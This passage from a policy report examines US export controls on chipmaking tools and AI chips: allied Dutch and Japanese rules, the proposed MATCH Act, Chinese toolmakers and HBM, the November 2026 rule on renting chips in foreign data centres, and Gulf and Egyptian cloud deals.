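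*New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the allies often acted discreetly to avoid Chinese retaliation. Both governments controlled items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023, so the paper goes too far when it says they cannot. Still, each new control needs a separate legal and political process in each country, so the allies cannot follow every change in American rules.

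The main remaining difference is that Dutch and Japanese rules apply mostly to listed products, while American rules also restrict ordinary items, such as spare parts, if they are bound for advanced Chinese factories. So ASML and Tokyo Electron can supply unlisted equipment and maintain what they have already sold more freely than their American competitors can.

### Exemptions in place of an agreement

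Washington can also try to control foreign tools without the supplier government's consent. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China, but it exempted equipment from several countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore.

The exemption gives allies a reason to keep their own controls, because Washington could withdraw it if they didn't. Something similar had already happened with two of ASML's older immersion models. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over shipments of these machines to advanced Chinese factories because they contained American parts. The following September, the Netherlands began requiring its own licenses for the same models, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. This returned the decision to the Dutch government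 but hardly changed China's access.

The United States restricted South Korean HBM without waiting for South Korea to adopt its own control. BIS's rule covers HBM made by Samsung and SK Hynix because their factories use American technology. Both companies have strong reasons to obey, since they need American equipment and sell much of their HBM to American chip designers.

### The MATCH Act

Many members of Congress think the exemptions leave too large a gap. In April 2026, a bipartisan group introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. FDD Action, a lobbying group that endorses the bill, presents it as a way to hold allied toolmakers to the restrictions American companies already face (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). The original bill would have banned sales of DUV lithography systems throughout China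 and restricted five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

A revised text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), lays out the procedure:

1. Within 90 days, officials identify the "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories that need stricter controls.
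2. American diplomats ask the supplier countries to adopt equivalent restrictions, including licences for servicing.
3. After 240 days, officials tell Congress which countries have not done so. The original deadline was 150 days. The Commerce Secretary can extend the new one once, by up to 60 days.
4. The Commerce Department applies American controls to tools from those countries, either directly or by restricting the American components inside them.

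The bill would greatly extend American authority over foreign products. BIS normally claims authority over a foreign-made item bound for China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. The bill would extend that authority to items with any controlled American parts at all. A $50 million Dutch machine would be covered if it contained a single such part worth $50,000, or 0.1 percent of its value. The bill also covers foreign tools that contain chips presumed to be made with American technology, which could be almost any modern machine.

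The revised bill has its own version of a foreign availability test. A tool counts as a chokepoint if no adversary country makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Sales by ASML would not count as foreign availability, because the bill is meant to stop them. Officials must also count everything in certain existing control list entries as a chokepoint, whatever Chinese companies can make. One of these entries is 3B001, which again covers etching tools despite the 2015 finding of foreign availability. New Chinese success in making etching tools would therefore not be enough to lift the controls on American ones.

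The countrywide controls would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, including those of the South Korean memory makers. The law would expire after five years. Washington could lift its controls on a supplier country's exports once that country adopted equivalent ones, but would have to reimpose them if the country later weakened its own.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. Until November's scandal over the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, Reiners thought the bill unlikely to pass. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a package of chip bills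 for the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

Dutch ministers have lobbied hard against the U.S. chip export control bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own industry to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but offered closer coordination through dialogue (Xinhua's *European allies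 oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)).

European governments object mostly to who decides on the controls. They have not gone as far as Britain and France did in the 1982 pipeline dispute, when the two countries forbade companies to obey the American order. Even if Congress passes the bill, Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over how strictly to apply it.

### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

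Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It was only 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened. The share varies widely by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Chinese supply |
|---|---|
| All chipmaking tools | 35% of the home market in 2025 |
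| Etching and thin-film deposition | 40% of the home market |
| Oxidation and diffusion furnaces | One company, Naura, supplies 60% of those on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines |
| Lithography | About 1% of China's needs |

These shares are imperfect evidence of quality. The government has reportedly told Chinese companies to buy domestic tools even when foreign ones are better, and CSIS thinks the gains probably come from factories making older chips. So a 40 percent share in etching does not mean Chinese etching tools can do 40 percent of the work in an advanced factory.

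A factory also needs every type of tool. A new plant with enough Chinese etchers and furnaces but no lithography machines could not make any chips. Foreign availability of one tool can therefore make the control on that tool futile while controls on others still limit production. For China's AI chips, lithography machines are the hardest tools to replace.

Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine. CSIS relays reports that the team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. If these reports are right, the prototype is good evidence that China has some of the necessary knowledge, but only weak evidence that it can make such machines in quantity. Second-hand parts won't be enough to equip a whole industry, and a production machine must also run reliably all day and place each layer of a chip precisely on the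 one below. Epoch AI expects China to produce advanced lithography machines only after 2030, and thinks that until then SMIC won't be able to print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometre-class process allows.

### Chinese HBM depends on foreign tools

Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the largest Chinese maker, to raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The forecast for the first increase now looks too optimistic, because volume production had not begun by late November. In Epoch AI's model, a smaller producer, XMC, adds only a tenth as much as CXMT.

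CXMT can catch up without buying memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, as long as it can get the tools to make its own. CSIS says CXMT relies heavily on ASML equipment. If the allies let it keep buying and servicing these machines, the memory shortage that now limits Huawei could ease considerably by 2028. The control on HBM sales can therefore work for a few years and still fail later because of the tools sold to CXMT today.

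Cutting off CXMT would also hurt buyers outside China. Memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and CSIS warns that losing Chinese output would push them up further. American data-centre companies would pay part of that increase, although those with long-term supply contracts have some protection.

### Do COCOM's conditions hold?

The chip controls have an advantage over COCOM because fewer companies supply the controlled goods. One company makes EUV machines, two make nearly all immersion machines and three make nearly all HBM outside China. All these companies are in the United States or countries that depend on it for defence or technology. Supply is less concentrated for etching and deposition tools, where Chinese companies are also strongest.

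The shared threat is weaker, at least in Europe. European governments have become much more suspicious of China, mainly because of its industrial overcapacity and hold over supply chains, according to Reiners. But they do not share Washington's wish to hold back Chinese AI, and European companies benefit from Chinese models as an alternative to closed American ones. A Dutch minister can support keeping EUV machines from China and still see little danger in selling it an older machine for making car chips.

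The costs are large and uneven. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, compared with about 16 percent in the United States. More recent reports put China's share at about a fifth. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. ASML's share is not directly comparable with the 10 percent ceiling in COCOM's case, which applies to whole countries, but ASML is the most important technology company in the Netherlands.

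China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. Beijing retaliated, causing shortages that shut Honda factories in Mexico. China also restricted rare earths that year in response to American trade measures, and the restrictions affected European companies too. New controls on chipmaking tools could expose a small country to retaliation for a policy Washington chose.

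The United States could stop ASML from building many of its machines, because ASML makes light sources in California and needs other American parts. But TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, and Intel needs them for its American factories, so cutting off those parts entirely would damage the industry that the controls are meant to protect. Washington could more credibly threaten to bar ASML from using American parts in machines for China while still allowing them in machines for Taiwan.

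Enforcement is patchy. Šefčovič says European controls have "no leakage". That may be true of new machines from ASML, but it is less plausible for second-hand equipment if the reports about the Shenzhen prototype are correct. Each EU country enforces its own export controls, and the EU has no equivalent of BIS. Smugglers also still get HBM into China despite American controls.

Washington has also weakened its own case by asking the Netherlands not to sell older lithography machines to China while allowing Nvidia to apply to sell the H200 there. Europeans made a similar complaint about American exceptions in COCOM.

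### A COCOM for chips?

Wolf and Weinstein have proposed a new export control regime among close allies that make important technologies. Unlike Wassenaar, it would exclude Russia and could address broader strategic concerns about China. A narrower version could include only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan for tools, with Germany for optics and South Korea for memory. With so few members, they should find it easier to agree on a list, and each supplier could be sure that the others were giving up the same sales.

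Part of such a system already exists. In 2024, BIS created a licence exception for exports of certain semiconductor and quantum items to countries with equivalent national controls. This rewards cooperation without a treaty, but it doesn't give members a common policy on individual sales to China.

CSIS raises several practical objections. The Netherlands and Japan would have to go through a long legislative process to join even a small regime covering DUV machines. BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier arrangements and has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. American tariffs and threats against allies have also made it harder for their governments to defend cooperation at home.

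A committee with a COCOM-style veto would let members block each other's sales. Washington could stop an ASML shipment to CXMT, but the Netherlands could also stop an Nvidia shipment to Alibaba. The United States would probably want the first power without the second. The MATCH Act avoids this exchange by requiring allies to match American controls while leaving Washington free to change its own. That would give the United States more control, but it gives allies less reason to maintain the system if American pressure eases.

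A more modest agreement seems easier to reach. The allies could agree on a short list covering EUV, the best immersion machines, the tools specific to HBM and the components that Chinese toolmakers cannot replace. They could treat servicing at a few named factories separately from the rest of China. CXMT would be the hardest case, because it makes both HBM for Huawei and ordinary memory, which is in short supply worldwide.

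### Are these controls still unilateral?

The control on EUV machines is effectively multilateral, because the only supplier's government refuses to allow sales and the technology is on the Wassenaar list. The controls on better immersion machines and many other advanced tools come from parallel national rules. No committee binds the three governments, but a Chinese factory that fails to get a licence in one country can't easily turn to another.

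The US control on HBM is legally unilateral, since South Korea has not adopted its own, but it has worked much like a multilateral one because every important foreign supplier obeys it. The suppliers comply because they need American technology and customers, not because their government has decided that selling to China is dangerous, so the control could weaken if they came to need them less.

The United States is still alone in restricting older lithography machines, unlisted parts and much servicing, so China can often get them from Dutch or Japanese companies. These are also the products and services that help SMIC and CXMT expand. The MATCH Act would close much of this gap if Washington enforced it and the allies complied, but it would do so by imposing American law on unwilling governments.

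## Does renting chips abroad defeat a control on selling them?

Renting has weakened the US controls on AI chips but has not defeated them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in a foreign data centre without breaking US export law. By one estimate, these rentals supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Large-scale renting now needs a US licence, and this rule will work only if data-centre operators find out who their customers really are.

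### Why renting was not an export

The EAR covers goods, software and technology exported from the United States or transferred abroad. A company that rents computing power receives none of these, because the chips stay in the data centre and do not change owner.

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS treated software similarly, letting a foreign customer use a program on an American server as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

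Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025. In practice it needed no US licence, and it could then rent all of them to a Chinese AI developer. The developer would have needed a licence to buy the same chips for its own building in Kuala Lumpur, because its parent company was Chinese, but it would have had the same computing power either way.

Chinese firms started renting chips early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

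Renting chips is still worse than owning them in some respects. The operator can cut off a customer overnight, and the US government can press it to do so. A weapons laboratory would also be reluctant to send secret work to a foreign data centre full of American equipment. Renting therefore undermined the aim of limiting China's AI industry more than the narrower aim of denying chips to China's military.

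### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers, and to report any who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have shown the government who was renting from American companies, but it would not have limited how much they rented. It would not have applied to a Singaporean company running its own data centre.

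BIS tried to use its existing powers in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned in guidance that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a data centre would use their chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. It also did little about models with both civilian and military uses, because a chip supplier would rarely know what a customer's customer planned to do with a finished model.

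BIS kept Chinese companies from buying chips for their foreign offices. Its January 2026 chip rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept the presumption of denial for licence applications from companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were, and guidance issued around the end of May confirmed that these companies needed a licence. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The guidance concerned who could acquire chips, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that could not get a licence still had a reason to rent them from somebody else.

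Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The Senate version has two Republican sponsors, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic ones, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It was still pending in early December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

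The administration acted before the Senate did. The release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to Chinese firms legally renting Nvidia chips abroad, and by August the administration was mapping how they did it (Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). It issued a rule three months later.

### How much did Chinese companies rent?

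The 30 percent estimate comes from Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). If the estimate is right, Chinese firms had 30 units of computing power abroad for every 70 at home, so renting increased their total by about 43 percent.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that the overseas computing power available to Chinese firms would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported these figures on 26 October, three weeks before BIS announced the rule, so they reflect what IFP expected without the rule.

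A million rented H100s is more than the 880,000 equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, to produce in all of 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the scale of renting, because the rented chips had accumulated over several years while the Huawei figure covers one. But renting was on course to grow by 1.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, about twice Huawei's expected 2026 production.

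Together, the two estimates imply that Chinese firms had about 3.3 million H100 equivalents, though this total is very rough because Hutong Research and IFP may not have counted the same chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without seeing into cloud providers' operations, and that this visibility would be worth having even if Washington did not intend to stop anyone from renting.

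Demand was still rising just before the rule. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad and worried that the Remote Access Security Act would end their access. Like smuggling, the rush is evidence that they did not consider Huawei's chips an adequate replacement for Nvidia's.

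### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called unheard of for a BIS rule (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send an advanced chip to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to certain customers. This lets BIS regulate the chip according to what its owner will do with it, without declaring that computing power is an export.

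1. The supplier identifies the customers. The rule concerns companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.
2. The supplier adds up the computing power that the data centre will provide to them, directly or through intermediaries. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.
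3. If the supplier knows that the total will exceed the threshold, it needs a licence before it ships the chips.
4. BIS reviews the application case by case, without a presumption of denial.

The threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, it comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of about 54,000, the limit is only about 220 chips, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

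A developer could still do useful work with 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with roughly the same computing speed, so 760 H100s could do the same training in about five months. They would be far too few to train a current frontier model. The threshold therefore allows rentals for research and small services but covers any rental large enough to matter for frontier development.

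**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP, and the rule applies. Without this provision, the threshold would soon have become meaningless, because the industry is already learning to run one cluster across several sites. Shilov (2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres.

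Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately ignored the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask who will use a new data centre. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate customers' direct and indirect owners. But if a customer deceives a supplier that investigated properly, the supplier may never have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

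The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad if their use changes. If a data centre in Thailand bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later offers 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. This is because the EAR treats a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. The operator needs the licence even if it took no part in the original purchase or another manufacturer has built the chips into a foreign server.

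Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". For an operator that expects to buy newer chips every year or two, losing access to American suppliers could cost more than losing its Chinese customers.

Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, do not need a licence. BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. This matters to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on one.

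Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Stan writes that companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption does not cover § 744.24, so the American company would still need a licence to supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

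A Chinese company may still be able to rent American chips located in the United States without a licence under § 744.24. The rule applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and renting out a chip in a Virginia data centre involves none of these. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the Remote Access Security Act is intended to bring some foreign use of computing power hosted in the United States under export control law.

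The rule also restricts Chinese companies but not Chinese models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model from DeepSeek and run it for customers in Europe or Brazil. An operator that does this on its own account is not necessarily supplying computing power to DeepSeek. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American leadership in data centres helps Chinese developers because others can run their models this way.

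### What happened in the first weeks

Chinese technology companies told investors almost immediately that the rule would hurt them. On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that with less advanced computing power, a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

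Lenders and suppliers also pulled back. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. If a B300 costs $40,000, the loan would pay for at most 12,000 chips, more than 50 times the number that reaches the threshold. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, according to Benjamin Ho, an equity strategist at Maybank.

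These reactions are good evidence that renting had been valuable and customers had no equally good alternative ready. They are weaker evidence of the rule's lasting effect. The 90 days had not run out, so operators could still serve many existing customers, and a bank may pause a loan just because it doesn't yet know how BIS will treat licence applications. Chinese executives also have some reason to blame American policy when their plans disappoint.

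Ho expects the slowdown in new models to worsen over the following months. Large companies should cope best because they invested early in data centres and hardware at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are more exposed, since they may have to rent scarce domestic chips from companies whose models compete with theirs. Importing more American chips was also difficult, because Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China despite holding some export licences, and Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

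Smuggling could replace some of the lost capacity. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. A foreign operator can switch off a rented chip but not a smuggled one. Tighter rules on renting therefore make controls on physical shipments more important.

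### Foreign availability or a gap in the control?

Renting an American chip abroad does not legally count as foreign availability, because the four criteria in Part 768 apply to items, not services. Even if BIS treated the chips as the relevant item, they would not meet the requirement for a non-US source. The H100s that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia are still the controlled product, and they remain subject to the EAR when a Malaysian company owns them.

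The remedy differs because the United States still has power over the supply. In 1989, factories in Hungary were assembling personal computers. Refusing to sell American ones could not remove the Hungarian machines, and lifting the control gave up little. The owner of a data centre full of H100s, by contrast, needs American companies for software, replacement parts and the next generation of chips. Washington can use that dependence to extend the control to renting, as it did in November.

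Lifting the ban on sales would have made little sense as a response to renting, because it would have let Chinese firms own chips they could previously only rent. The United States would also have lost its ability to cut them off later. A gap in a control is a reason to ask whether the government can close it without unacceptable drawbacks.

If it can't, the legal distinction stops mattering in practice. Operators that reliably concealed their Chinese customers would weaken the chip controls much as dealers in American computers weakened the controls of the 1990s. The rule also wouldn't apply to data centres running non-US chips, because § 744.24 depends on authority over the hardware.

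Extending the control requires some help from other governments, as the negotiations under Part 768 do, but the new rule relies more on threats. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. American officials still cannot freely inspect a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. When Commerce Department agents checked Megaspeed's operations, they worked with Singaporean law enforcement, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

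### Can the rule work?

Operators may not know enough about their customers. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company in a third country, or tell the operator it was running a recommendation system while it trained a language model. Both kinds of work can run on the same hardware, and a data centre that respects its customers' privacy may not look at what they run.

The Megaspeed case shows how slow verification can be. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, but the criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026. At IFP's projected rate of growth, Chinese firms could rent much more computing power in two and a half years.

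But renting chips on a large scale is harder to hide than buying them on a small scale. A customer that needs 20,000 chips working together for months has to sign a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies outside the main AI developers have a plausible use for that much computing power. The operator can also demand proof of who owns the customer halfway through a contract and stop the service if the answers are unsatisfactory, whereas an exporter has little control over a chip after delivery. These checks only help if the operator wants to comply, which is why the threat of losing future American chips is central to the rule.

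Another objection is that customers will split their accounts. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and keep every contract below the threshold. How well this works may depend on whether BIS applies the limit to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Its explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Without a licence, one operator could serve very few Chinese customers if BIS counts them together, but might serve dozens if it counts them separately. Morrison Foerster says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

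Splitting the chips across sites would be cumbersome at the scale Chinese firms had reached. To keep 1 million H100s within the limit at 760 per site, they would need more than 1,300 separate, unlinked data centres, even on the stricter reading. The chips would also be much less useful for training a large model together, and linking the sites to fix this would bring them back over the limit.

Splitting chips into separate groups of 700 hinders running a finished model less than training one, since each group can serve different users. The rule should therefore be better at limiting the training of frontier models than at limiting how many people Chinese companies can serve.

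Restricting remote access would also hurt American firms. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as restrict adversaries. Cloud companies would lose Chinese customers and have to investigate all the others, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips to data centres built for Chinese tenants. Honest customers with complicated ownership might have to wait longer for service.

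The loss of chip sales looks bearable. The 1.8 million H100 equivalents that IFP expected Chinese firms to add abroad in 2027 equal about 8 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026. As long as other customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell most of those chips elsewhere. American cloud companies may gain business in the five newly restricted countries, because they can equip data centres there more easily than local competitors. Smaller foreign operators face a heavier burden and have the most reason to look for other suppliers.

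Much will depend on which licences BIS grants. Case-by-case review lets it approve a harmless service, but also lets the White House trade access to chips for concessions from Beijing. In its 2 December note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group judges a path between such bargaining and robust enforcement more likely than either. The Megaspeed affair supports that expectation. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid upsetting relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

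## Can cloud companies outside the United States replace American computing power?

Cloud companies outside the United States cannot yet replace American computing power. Most of them run American AI chips, and US export law still applies to those chips abroad. Huawei can offer systems without American chips, but it had no confirmed foreign sale of its Ascend chips by late August 2026, and it began renting them to customers outside China only on 30 November.

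### Foreign companies with American chips

Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using American equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, the chips stay subject to the EAR no matter who owns them. Chips from a European or South Korean designer might not avoid the rule, because the factories able to make them also use American equipment.

Washington applies this authority more strictly to some countries than to others. The rules require a licence to send the most powerful chips to any destination. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS was enforcing this in July 2026 only for countries on the US national security, missile technology or arms embargo lists, and for companies with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Saudi Arabia and Egypt are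 on the missile list, so a Saudi company needed a licence for chips that a Dutch one could buy without one. Since November, both have also needed a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Alibaba and Tencent have the least freedom. Both run data centres outside China, but they need a licence for advanced American chips even for those sites, because they are headquartered in China. They can use chips they bought before the controls covered their foreign subsidiaries, rent computing power from other companies or install Chinese chips. Neither publishes how many AI chips it runs abroad.

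Some of the largest foreign buyers are in the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42, a company backed by the Abu Dhabi state, and to Humain, which Saudi Arabia owns (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements. At $40,000 a chip, the full allowance would cost each company $1.4 billion.

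European cloud companies such as Nebius and Nscale also rely mainly on Nvidia, as did Megaspeed in Singapore.

| Provider | Main AI chips | US licence needed to buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 (United Arab Emirates) | Nvidia | No, but the exemption may end in April 2027 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Nvidia | Yes |
| Nebius and Nscale, at sites in Western Europe | Nvidia | Not in practice |
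| Malaysian and Singaporean companies | Nvidia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Alibaba and Tencent outside China | Not published | Yes, for advanced American chips |
| Huawei Cloud outside China | Huawei Ascend | Huawei supplies its own, but BIS says using them may break US rules |

### What the Gulf gave in return

In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not Saudi Arabia, into a country group made up mostly of NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

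The move did not open the UAE to every buyer. BIS still requires licences for AI chips there, except for:

- UAE government agencies, though not companies that the government owns;
- G42 and Core42;
- approved American companies and their UAE subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Apple and xAI.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 unusually requires them to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their status. *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the approval as expiring automatically on that date unless BIS acts. If the two become US companies, the Gulf's best-known AI cloud will no longer be foreign even in ownership.

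The approval lets G42 buy chips without a licence but does not override controls on what it does with them. G42 still needs a licence to supply Chinese customers above the limit set in November. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can check on shipments more easily than an official in Washington could.

BIS justified the favourable treatment partly by the UAE's role in the war with Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Adeli (2026) calls this approach negotiated inclusion in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given 18 trusted partners almost free access to American chips and limited access for most other countries. Washington now bargains with countries one at a time, so the UAE can get better terms than the rule would have given it, but it can also lose them. A Chinese developer would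 take a risk by relying on a Gulf cloud whose access to new chips depends on American goodwill.

### The contest in Egypt

In August 2026, Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and promised to finish within 12 months. According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), it offered 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or older 910Bs, would run finished models in two smaller clusters.

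The State Department began assembling a rival bid around Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September, but on 9 September Egypt's government announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia's technology (Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026)).

Vodafone Business, the African technology company Cassava and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric, none of them American, signed a $1bn deal for an AI data centre in Egypt. Cassava will operate the centre and rent out its chips, according to Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*. The chips will need American approval, although Egypt calls the centre "sovereign".

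Lee puts the centre's size at 200 megawatts and Williams at an initial 20 megawatts, so the larger figure may be a long-term plan. The budget fits the smaller figure much better. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts would supply about 13,000 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $530 million, leaving money for the building. The chips alone for 200 megawatts would cost more than $5 billion.

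Even the 20-megawatt version would be far larger than Huawei's offer of 2,008 Ascend 950s, which equal about 300 of Nvidia's B300s in 4-bit arithmetic. The Nvidia centre could have more than 40 times as much computing power.

Egypt could still buy Ascend chips for other purposes. Adeli writes that the system Huawei proposed would support military and surveillance work as well as a national population database. A government might prefer to keep such work off hardware that depends on American goodwill, and a small system might be enough.

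### Huawei chips outside China

Huawei has been trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad since at least 2025, but most of its known efforts have led to offers and discussions rather than working data centres.

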